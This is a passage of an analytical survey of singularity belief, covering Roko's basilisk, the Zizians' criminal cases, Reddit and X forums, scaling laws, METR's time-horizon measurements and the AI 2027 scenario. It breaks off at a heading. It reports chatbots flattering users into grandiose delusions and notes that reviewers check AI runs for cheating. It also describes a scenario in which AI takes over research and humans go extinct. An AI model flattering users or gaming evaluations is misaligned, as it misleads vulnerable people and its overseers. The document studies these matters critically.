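In a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers and related communities, roughly 1,500 people answered a question about Roko's argument. About 5% thought it was correct, 23% thought it was correct but did not apply for other reasons, and 72% thought it was wrong. About 9% said they had felt anxious about the basilisk, and another 12% said they had, but only because they worried about everything. The idea frightened more respondents than accepted it, but they were still a minority, so the popular picture of a terrified community was wrong. The respondents were volunteers, and the survey took place six years after the post, so it cannot show what members believed in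 2010.

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the episode in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2018) as a case of implicit religion, the scholar Edward Bailey's term for secular commitments that function as a religion in people's lives, whether or not those people consider them religious. Roko's basilisk closely resembles Pascal's wager. In both arguments, people have reason to change how they live because a being far more powerful than they are may reward or punish them, and the consequences are so great that doubt seems too risky.

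Unlike Pascal's God, whose existence doesn't depend on how anyone bets, the basilisk can exist only if people build it. It also threatens only those who have heard of it, so a believer who wanted to protect others would keep silent instead of preaching. An account of the whole community as an implicit religion has to explain why most members rejected the argument. The account fits the few who lost sleep over the argument better, but it doesn't show whether the threat is credible, which depends on the incentives.

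### The Zizians

A few people on the edge of the LessWrong community tried to live by an unusual reading of its decision theory. Reporters call them Zizians after Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to join the rationalist and effective altruist movements. Those it describes do not use the name. LaSota's lawyers say she and her friends have not formed a cult, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

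They combined anarchism and strict veganism with a fear of what AI might do to all sentient life, including animals. They believed that the two halves of a brain can have different values and even different genders. They took from timeless decision theory the lesson that a person must resolutely oppose blackmail and other perceived wrongs. They reasoned that opponents have less to gain from pressuring someone if they can predict that the person will never yield.

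The theory does not support such a general rule. Refusing to pay a blackmailer removes the motive for blackmail only if the blackmailer can predict the refusal. A tax inspector who knows nothing of a person's philosophy will send the same bill either way, so resisting harms that person without deterring the inspector. A reason to refuse a threat is also not a reason for violence, and Yudkowsky advised people to ignore the basilisk.

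LaSota and her associates fell out with the community's institutions well before the deaths that made them known. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs training workshops, stopped inviting her to its events after staff raised concerns. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and others at a protest against one of its events. The protesters accused the centre and Yudkowsky's institute of misusing donations and discriminating against transgender women.

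Investigators have since linked people in or near the group to six deaths. Two of the dead, Emma Borhanian and Ophelia Bauckholt, were associates of the group.

| Deaths | Charges | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Borhanian, November 2022. Her landlord, Curtis Lind, shot her in California during what he described as an attack on him | Murder charges against two of his alleged attackers, on the theory that the attack led to her death | Trial due in January 2027 |
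| Richard and Rita Zajko, December 2022, shot at home in Pennsylvania | Murder, burglary and conspiracy charges against their daughter, Michelle Zajko | Charged in June 2026; she denies involvement |
| Lind, January 2025, stabbed in California | Murder charge against a 22-year-old data scientist | No reported verdict |
| The border agent David Maland and Bauckholt, January 2025, in a shootout in Vermont | Murder charge against Teresa Youngblut over Maland's death | Not-guilty plea; prosecutors seek the death penalty |

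None of these cases had produced a reported conviction for any of the deaths by early December 2026. The Pennsylvania prosecutor says that Zajko did not act alone. He also acknowledged that investigators had no "smoking gun" (Barmann, 2026, *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering*). Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. She is also charged with supplying the gun that killed Maland.

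In Vermont, Youngblut's lawyers argued in July that there were reasons to doubt the law enforcement accounts of the shooting (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). The court held its first hearing in more than a year on 28 September. The judge was concerned about how slowly the government was sharing its evidence with the defence and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

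LaSota, Zajko and a third associate, Daniel Blank, face state charges in Maryland of trespassing and illegally possessing guns and drugs. LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. In November she was preparing to represent herself in that case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). None of the reported charges against her are for the killings.

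Even convictions would not show that decision theory caused the deaths. Prosecutors allege that Lind was killed to stop him testifying about the earlier attack, an ordinary motive for murder. The man accused of killing him dictated to reporters a statement addressed to Yudkowsky, in which he described himself as a former follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it. Thousands of people have read the same essays on blackmail and prediction, and no evidence shows that they are more violent than anyone else. A belief that the world would soon end may have made a few isolated people easier to lead, but testing that would require knowing what they believed and what they did, and the trials have yet to establish what they did.

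## Mass forums: Reddit, Facebook and X, 2008–2026

Roko's readers were a small group interested in decision theory. Many more people have encountered the idea of the singularity on Reddit, where users post links and comments in forums called subreddits. Reddit began letting users create their own subreddits in January 2008, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Reddit*, and Know Your Meme's *The Singularity* dates r/singularity to January 29, 2008. By November 2026, r/singularity had about four million members.

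### Small groups before ChatGPT

The early popular groups were small. A Facebook page called "The Singularity" had 2,932 likes in March 2012, a year after Time magazine published the article "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" on Kurzweil's forecasts.

Another Facebook group, Singularity 2045, treated Kurzweil's date as a deadline. Its organisers asked members to send a message such as "Nanobot revolution, AI aware, technological utopia" to friends or strangers at 20:45 on the first day of every month, because they thought greater awareness would bring the singularity sooner. The anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey was listed as an administrator, though he may have had nothing to do with the messages. A message could speed up the singularity only if it reached someone able to build or fund AI, and this one didn't include anything for such a person to do. Other believers were more troubled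 by people who treated the singularity as their retirement plan, as the Extropians had worried about passivity.

The website FutureTimeline opened in October 2008 to chronicle predictions, and its forum has a long-running "official thread" on the singularity. A thread about why the singularity had not gone mainstream ran to more than 200 pages on an American forum about where to live. Searches for "singularity" are a poor guide to interest in the idea during these years, because one of the largest peaks came in July 2010 with the release of a video game called Singularity.

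### Four million subscribers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and r/singularity soon became a mass forum. The Hive Index's *About r/singularity* and its page on a general AI forum, *About r/artificial*, give the number of people who joined each year, but neither has a figure for 2022.

| Year | Joined r/singularity | Joined r/artificial |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | 29,000 | 37,000 |
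| 2018 | 8,000 | 22,000 |
| 2019 | 17,000 | 29,000 |
| 2020 | 33,000 | 34,000 |
| 2021 | 42,000 | 26,000 |
| 2023 | 1.6 million | 491,000 |
| 2024 | 1.8 million | 342,000 |
| 2025 | 342,000 | 211,000 |
| 2026, to November | 223,000 | 166,000 |

r/singularity had just over 955,000 members in mid-2023, and Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To* listed 3,809,357 members by January 2026. The total was therefore about 3.9 million in mid-2026.

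General interest in AI explains part of the jump, since r/artificial grew too. Reddit as a whole also grew, to more than 120 million daily users (Fortune, 2026). But r/singularity gained slightly fewer members than r/artificial between 2013 and 2021, and more than three times as many since 2023. Reddit's automatic recommendations may explain some of the difference.

The number of new members fell by four-fifths in 2025 and dropped again in 2026, although AI kept improving and several technology leaders said that the singularity had begun. In July 2026, when Altman said it had, 21,000 people joined, about as many as in February or April. If growth had continued at its 2024 pace, the forum would have about seven million members by now. Its membership has instead roughly followed an S-curve.

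Joining r/singularity takes one click, and most members probably never write anything. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes its 955,000 members as people who actively discuss the singularity, but the paper's data do not show this. The researchers searched Reddit for comments containing words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023, and collected 33,912 from 388 subreddits. r/singularity supplied 6,797 of them, more than any other forum, but only 2,674 people wrote them, equal to less than 0.3% of the membership. The search surely missed many comments, but even ten times as many writers would be under 3%.

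People can also remain members of a forum after they lose interest in it. r/ChatGPT had 2.8 million members when Sherwood News' *Subpar* reported that the subreddit's posters were drifting away. Its busiest day had 5,800 comments, and one post by a worker who had lost a job to AI drew about 3,000 comments in less than 24 hours.

Much of what people post on r/singularity is ordinary technology news. Of the 67 posts in the five most used categories that the Hive Index listed for a month in late 2026, 20 were memes or other jokes. One joke extended a piece of celebrity gossip exponentially until it involved more people than are alive, so some members know the standard objection to exponential forecasts.

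Forums that require more commitment are far smaller. Notifier lists five whose descriptions openly promote or study the singularity, with a combined membership of about 39,000, or 1% of r/singularity's total. This is not an upper limit on the number of believers, who may see no need to join a second forum. Subscriber counts show that millions of people have at some point wanted to read about AI in a forum named after the singularity. The number who expect a singularity could be anywhere from tens of thousands to a few million.

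### What members hope for

The most common hopes on these forums are personal. Members write about living for centuries, about "full-dive" virtual reality that would feed a simulated world directly into the brain, and about never working again because machines do every job and the state pays everyone an income. DiscordHunt lists a singularity chat server, opened four weeks after ChatGPT's release, whose topics include radical life extension and mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer). One utopian blogger promised in 2015 that by 2045 there would be no governments, jobs, crime or war.

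De Grey coined "Methuselarity" for the moment when medicine starts to add more than a year to life expectancy every year. If a 50-year-old has 30 years left and medicine adds 0.2 of a year to that every year, the person lives another 37.5 years. At 0.9 of a year, they live another 300, and at a full year, they always have 30 years left. In the longest-lived countries, life expectancy at birth rose by about a quarter of a year per year for a century and a half, and it has risen more slowly since. To reach the Methuselarity, medicine would have to advance at least four times as fast as its best sustained pace.

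This hope gives believers a reason to hurry. In *Do not miss the cutoff for immortality!*, the forum user Oliver--Klozoff (2023) urged readers to improve their odds of living forever by persuading others to make reaching the singularity "as quickly and safely as possible" humanity's common project. LessWrong's moderators rejected the post.

Believers who agree about the danger of a singularity can still disagree about whether to delay it, depending on their age. Suppose a rushed singularity has a 20% chance of killing everyone, thirty more years of safety research would cut this to 5%, and success ends ageing. A 60-year-old with a 30% chance of living another thirty years has an 80% chance of surviving if the world rushes and about 29% if it waits. For a 20-year-old with a 95% chance of living that long, the chances are 80% and about 90%. Waiting is also better for humanity as a whole. Many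 LessWrong members give weight to future generations, so they would accept the delay, but someone who mainly wants to escape death may not.

Qi and colleagues' data suggest that r/singularity was more cheerful than the forums closest to LessWrong. Its comments about AI were more often positive than negative, while those on r/Futurology and r/slatestarcodex, a forum for readers of Scott Alexander's blog, were more often negative. Qi and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to sort the comments, then checked its results against 200 comments that two researchers had labelled by hand. It scored 0.7 out of 1, so it made a fair number of mistakes. It also counted praise for ChatGPT as a writing tool as positive, though someone who likes the tool may still fear extinction.

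Both moods appear in FutureTimeline's thread *The Singularity*. In August 2024 one user wrote, "I'm a transhumanist too, but I am not rich", and argued that everyone must have equal access to AI and human enhancement, or the poor would become "a lesser species". The user thought it would be better never to build human-level AI than to let it put the rich further ahead. Another user replied that everyone might be "equally dead".

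For some people, hope for the Singularity begins in despair about human institutions. In *If you had faith in humanity, would you still pray, to a machine god* (2026), the LessWrong member don't_wanna_be_stupid_any_more describes growing up in Libya through two civil wars and living barely above the poverty line. As a teenager, the writer believed only a cataclysm could fix the country, and later met people online who talked the same way about all of humanity.

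### Predicted years and a disappointed believer

Around each New Year, r/singularity members post the years in which they expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the full range of human mental work), superintelligence and the singularity. The replies come from volunteers who define these terms differently, and the forum's membership has changed enormously. If nine veterans all say 2045, and ten newcomers then join and say 2030, the median moves fifteen years closer even though nobody has revised a forecast. Showing that members have changed their minds would require following the same people from year to year.

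A poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, asked respondents for the years by which they thought AGI and the singularity each had a 50% chance of arriving. Respondents could take the singularity to mean either explosive economic growth or a point beyond which they could not predict the future, so two people who gave the same year may have expected different events.

FutureTimeline's thread shows how individual believers revise their expectations. In August 2024 the forum discussed a news report that OpenAI was using a reasoning model called Strawberry to produce training data for its next large model, Orion. One user hoped for AGI by November. Another wrote that if Orion helped create its successor, this was "literally the beginning of the singularity". Such a loop does exist in AI development, but, as with Engelbart's tools, that does not show that each round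 brings a larger gain than the last.

A user called Tadasuke had lost patience by then. He had compared Sony's games consoles and found that their energy efficiency had risen by about 19% a year between 2013 and 2020. He also calculated that desktop processors took four years to double in speed at a constant price. Kurzweil's formula requires a doubling time of 11 months by 2025. Tadasuke expected the world economy to keep growing at 3.5% a year and saw "a gradual evolution of everything". Another user told him he was demanding the technology of the 2030s and 2040s now.

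His measurements were a fair test of Kurzweil's curve, which concerns what an ordinary buyer gets for the money, but a poor guide to AI, which companies were training and running in data centres. Everyone who talks to a chatbot uses specialised AI chips remotely, though he thought hardly anyone used them. He also estimated that existing technology could still make AI chips six times faster at the same price and power, and software ten times more efficient. Together those gains would allow sixty times as much AI for the same money, which hardly supports his pessimism.

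### Accelerationists and "doomers"

As r/singularity grew, its most enthusiastic members began to complain about doubters. Some moved to r/accelerate, whose founders, according to Latin Times, wanted a pro-singularity alternative to r/singularity and r/futurology. One accelerationist forum with 30,911 members says that "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs aren't welcome" ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow AI down). Another, with 125 members, excludes even people who are neutral. Agreement inside such a forum is not evidence of what singularity believers in general think, because the moderators remove people who disagree.

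In 2022, the same impatience became a movement on X, then still called Twitter. Its supporters call it effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The name is a play on effective altruism, many of whose members worry about extinction. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* names the physicist Guillaume Verdon as a leader and the investor Marc Andreessen as a prominent supporter, and sums up their message as "accelerate or die". Supporters call their opponents "decels" or "doomers".

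*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), a critical paper, lists the movement's main arguments:

- everything good comes from growth;
- free markets are the best way to organise a technological society;
- human needs and wants are infinite;
- people should link intelligence and energy use in a feedback loop that drives both to infinity.

Growth has brought longer lives and less poverty, but not every kind of growth is good. A society can speed up medicine while slowing down weapons, so "accelerate or die" leaves out most of the choices. The paper objects above all to faith in markets, which it calls an eighteenth-century system for managing twenty-first-century technology. Their age is a weak reason to distrust markets, and a better one is that a company developing a dangerous product keeps the profit if it works, while strangers bear much of the loss if it fails.

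The feedback loop would not reach infinity either. Let I be machine intelligence and E energy use, and suppose that each grows in proportion to the other, with a and b as constants:

dI/dt = aE and dE/dt = bI

Both then approach exponential growth at a rate of √(ab), so they remain finite at every date. Energy would limit their growth long before that mattered. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use grew by 10% a year, it would equal all that sunlight in about 95 years. Expanding into space, as some accelerationists want, could postpone this limit, but the speed of light would still cap growth.

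The movement draws on an older tradition among programmers. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes how the American government once controlled exports of encryption software as munitions, and how technologists campaigned for the right to share it across borders. People who remember that campaign may see limits on AI as the same mistake. The comparison is reasonable for small open programs, but much weaker for a system that could cause harm on its own.

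Some accelerationists also believe in "hyperstition", the idea that predictions can make themselves come true. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Land, who argued that capitalism is especially sensitive to confidence. Singularity 2045 had relied on a simpler version of it. Belief in fast progress can produce some of that progress, because confident investors pay for more chips and researchers, but it cannot make research problems easier or overcome physical limits.

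On 22 November 2026, Musk responded on X to a claimed 25-fold improvement in the safety of Tesla's driving software with "Welcome to the singularity", and told another user that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". In *Welcome to the Singularity*, a thread on the conservative American forum Free Republic, one user suggested calling the date Singularity Day and another alluded to the number of the beast in the Book of Revelation. Safer driving software is not evidence that machines are designing better machines or that the future has become unpredictable.

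### The bans on r/accelerate

In 2025 the moderators of r/accelerate announced that they had been quietly banning users who believed they had made an incredible discovery, or had "created a god or become a god". They had banned more than 100 and had seen more such users that month, according to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*. Posts about people who thought a chatbot was sentient, divine or passing them secret knowledge had begun to spread across Reddit in early May.

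The moderators blamed the chatbots' flattery. One called language models "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines", "glazing" being slang for excessive praise, and said they strengthened "unstable and narcissistic personalities". The explanation is plausible, because a chatbot's praise for a user's grand theory could encourage the user to propose a grander one. The timing also fits, since OpenAI had withdrawn an update to ChatGPT in late April because it was too flattering.

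The bans do not show how common these delusions were, because the moderators were judging only posts. Their insulting name for the banned users, "schizoposters", is not a diagnosis. Even if expecting a singularity does not make anyone ill, a forum for news of superintelligence will attract people who think they have found it. The moderators wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, but they refused to treat a chatbot's output as evidence that it had arrived.

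### Changed lives

The evidence that the belief changes major decisions is mostly individual stories. Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later left. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* reports that she told Forbes she was afraid she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI", and that she expected human extinction in most scenarios. Her account is good evidence of her own reasons, but it does not show how many students have left for the same reasons. Enrolment figures would not settle this, because they do not record why students leave, and Futurism adds that many others are dropping out to join AI companies.

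Savings and medical plans are harder still to trace. Someone who expects money to lose its meaning may stop saving for retirement, while someone who expects ageing to end may spend more on staying healthy until then. Forum posts show these intentions only when people choose to mention them. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) drew on the latest 500 posts from r/singularity and from each of ten other subreddits on companion chatbots, mental health, religion and spirituality. Such a sample can show what people talk about, but measuring how their lives changed would require asking members and comparable outsiders what they had done with their money, studies and health.

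Some people who expect rapid AI progress advise against drastic choices. When effective altruists discussed how to plan their lives around such progress, one strongly discouraged almost everyone from leaving college without an excellent alternative. This person thought a degree might become more valuable, because once AI could complete test assignments, employers would find it harder to judge applicants by them.

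## New trend lines for AI, 2020–2026

Adams measured coal, von Foerster counted people and Kurzweil counted calculations per dollar. Each then had to argue that his curve was related to intelligence. Since 2020 researchers have measured AI systems directly. The charts believers post today show how much a model improves with more computing power or how long a task it can finish.

### Scaling laws

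A language model predicts text one word or fragment of a word at a time, giving a probability to every option for what comes next. Researchers score it by its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next, averaged over many passages. A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the correct next word or fragment a probability of about 5% (e⁻³).

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power of the computing used in training:

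L = a·C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss, C is the amount of computing and a is a constant. Some of the reported trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. The table starts from a loss of 3.

| Computing | Loss | Typical probability given to the right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 7% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 22% |

Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing (2²⁰). Returns diminish steeply, but the law was unusually reliable, so a company could estimate what a model a hundred times larger would achieve before paying for it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a minimum loss to the formula, since even a perfect model couldn't predict a writer's every next word with certainty.

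The scaling law includes no feedback from better AI to faster progress. If computing grows fourfold a year, the loss falls by about 7% a year. If budgets stop growing, progress depends on cheaper chips and better methods. *AI in 2030*, a forecast from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls the scaling of computing "the key to AI progress". On that view, AI has improved steadily because companies have multiplied their spending.

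Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. It is averaged over billions of words, and it hardly changes when a model learns to multiply because few sentences depend on multiplication. Forecasters trying to predict when machines would match a scientist needed a way to infer ability from loss.

### Aschenbrenner's straight lines

In his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that accepting this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

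By his count, the computing used to train the best models was growing about 3.2-fold a year (half an order of magnitude). Better algorithms added about the same again, so "effective" computing grew about tenfold a year. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", such as letting a model use tools or reason step by step before answering. He wrote that in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He therefore expected another increase of about 100,000-fold by the end of 2027 to bring a similar jump.

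Someone could accept every trend line on Aschenbrenner's graph and still doubt the labels beside it, because only the inputs are measured. By Kaplan's formula, a 100,000-fold increase in compute would cut the loss by 44%, but nobody knows what loss corresponds to a researcher's ability. The school grades are loose analogies, since GPT-4 knew more law than any teenager but failed at puzzles that a child can solve.

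He expected automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. This further prediction depends on the returns to research, which straight trend lines don't measure.

### How METR times a task

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, replaced the school grades with hours. They work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the AI completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

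1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours give two hours.
2. The AI attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time, and finds where it crosses 50%.

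One way to write the curve is

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success declines. When t equals h, P is one half whatever b is. Toby Ord noted in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a task an AI now completes half the time will be one it completes 80% of the time two doublings later. The 80% horizon is therefore about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which makes b about 1. On this curve an AI with a one-hour horizon completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 20% of four-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person 36 seconds.

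Results on individual tasks are less regular. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. They wrote that if the trend carried over to ordinary software work, AI would within five years automate many tasks that take a person a month. An exponential fitted their data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR does not fit an S-curve to the data because it has seen no slowdown and early data can't show where such a curve would level off.

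The chart spread far beyond specialists. The news site Transformer reports in *Against the METR graph* that researchers and businesspeople posted it "to death" on X. The article also cites a Google DeepMind engineer who said the chart was many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter.

### From one hour to a working year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from a one-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour horizon takes about 11 doublings (log₂ 2,000). That would take 77 months, or 6.4 years, if each doubling takes seven months, and 44 months, or 3.7 years, if each takes four.

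Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour when it came out in February 2025, so the table starts from that date. The last column adds the two doublings needed for 80% reliability.

| Doubling time | Years to 2,000 hours | Date at 50% | Date at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.4 | Mid-2031 | September 2032 |
| 4 months | 3.7 | October 2028 | June 2029 |
| 89 days, METR's figure since 2024 | 2.7 | October 2027 | April 2028 |

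The choice of doubling time moves the date by almost four years, and a wide range of doubling times fits the data. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, which works out to 3.6 doublings in a year, or one every 3.3 months. But the 95% interval on its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could have been anywhere from two to five months.

According to METR, a 2,000-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a year of someone's job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs require dealing with other people and knowing an organisation's history. METR's contractors start without that history, so it compares an AI to a new hire rather than an experienced employee.

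Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raises the opposite doubt. A team can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but it can divide up a month's work, and it always divides up a project that takes years. If most long projects are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might, with good record-keeping, make progress on projects of any size. Going from one-hour to 80-hour tasks takes only 6.3 doublings, or 25 months at four months each. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this approach probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months.

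### What the 2026 revisions changed

In January, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time for the whole period stayed at about 196 days, but the figure since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the figure since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The recent trend became steeper because the new tasks changed the estimates for the same models, lowering those for GPT-4 by 35% to 57% and raising the one for GPT-5 by 55%.

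METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated how long the others would take them. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent time horizon estimates by up to a quarter. METR (2026) warned that, as models solved nearly every task in the set, results were becoming more sensitive to such statistical choices. Since May its chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

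In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on LessWrong on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This is expected because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move a forecast date by five to eight months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the slope.

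*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis from October, found that going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold steps on METR's chart. Models that kept doubling their horizons at a steady pace were therefore improving faster than the chart suggests, but forecasters can't assume that the next tenfold step will be as easy as the last.

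*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, from 20 November, adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Progress remained exponential on tasks where a program can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR now rates the best models' test designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier they were clearly below it.

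### AI 2027

The best-known forecast to use METR's trend is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, AI becomes better than any human programmer in March 2027 and then takes over AI research. It reaches superintelligence around the end of that year, and one version of the scenario ends with human extinction.

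The forecast behind the scenario did not simply extend METR's line. Its authors gave substantial weight to a faster-than-exponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the later ones take 3.6, 3.2, 2.9 and so on, and the sum of the whole infinite series is

4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, as in recursive Moore's law with r equal to 1.8. An AI with a one-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours in 27 months instead of 44.

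In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the models. One of titotal's main objections was that the current horizon, a measured input, hardly affects the result. If AI could manage only one-second tasks today, the 2,000-hour date would move back by almost four years on the ordinary exponential. On the shrinking curve it would move back by only nine months, from 27 months away to 36, because that curve reaches infinity within the same 40 months whatever the starting point. titotal also complained that the forecasters gave too little reason for the 10%, and that a graph they had circulated showed a different curve from the one in their code.

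Eli Lifland, who had built much of the model, thanked titotal and corrected several errors, but he defended the general shape of the model's curve. He argued that people can take on tasks of any length, so a machine with all the relevant human skills must have an infinite horizon, and a curve that never reaches infinity can't describe the approach to human ability. He also thought a rough model was better than none.

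Lifland's argument is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards somewhere, and Cotra's point about dividing up long projects supports it. But the argument implies acceleration at horizons of weeks or months, where tasks start to split into smaller ones. It is no reason to assume that, from a horizon of one hour onwards, each doubling takes a tenth less time than the last. titotal was right that the early date came largely from that assumption.

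The forecasters have since revised their dates in both directions. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario appeared. In late 2025 he moved it to about 2030, and a new model from the AI Futures Project put full coding automation a few years later than the old one had, mainly because its assumed pace for partly automated research was slower. By November 2026 he again expected superintelligence in 2027.

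### Tests on real work

Two companies have begun to publish how well AI does the jobs their own staff give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the results were uneven, with agents succeeding at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and failing at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

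*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with the forecasts. METR can't yet measure the newest models properly, so Naam estimated their time horizons from their scores on an index of other benchmarks. For the best models on 1 September, this gave 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, compared with OpenAI's own figure of about 12 minutes (a 133-fold gap) and Google's of about nine minutes (177-fold). For models with the same benchmark score, the gap was smaller, at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. For the curve in AI 2027, it was more than a hundredfold. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either curve predicted.

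Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers to make the same repairs, so a task that takes a researcher one hour may count as five or more hours on METR's scale. Some real requests are also badly specified or impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. Even after a generous allowance for both, AI is much less dependable in a laboratory than a casual reader of METR's chart would expect.

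The evidence of slow growth is less convincing. On METR's curve, a rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of fixed length means the 50% horizon almost tripled in seven months, doubling about every four and a half months. Naam's slower figure is for 80% reliability. Both figures can be right if agents are quickly learning to do hard tasks some of the time while still failing at easy ones. A company that wants to leave agents unsupervised cares more about the failures.

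In November, Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work. These are weaknesses of judgement, which METR's tests also found.

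Yet AI may already be speeding up its own development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic between August and October. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the increase to AI assistance. On those figures, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the earlier one, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The estimate of the overall pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central number.

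Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger close to the LessWrong community, noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that this was several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule and that METR saw no bottleneck. A feedback loop could produce a doubled pace in its early stages, but a loop that settles at twice the old speed would look the same so far. METR would have to find the pace still rising in later assessments to show that the loop had not settled.

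### Patel, Erdil and the forecasters' panel

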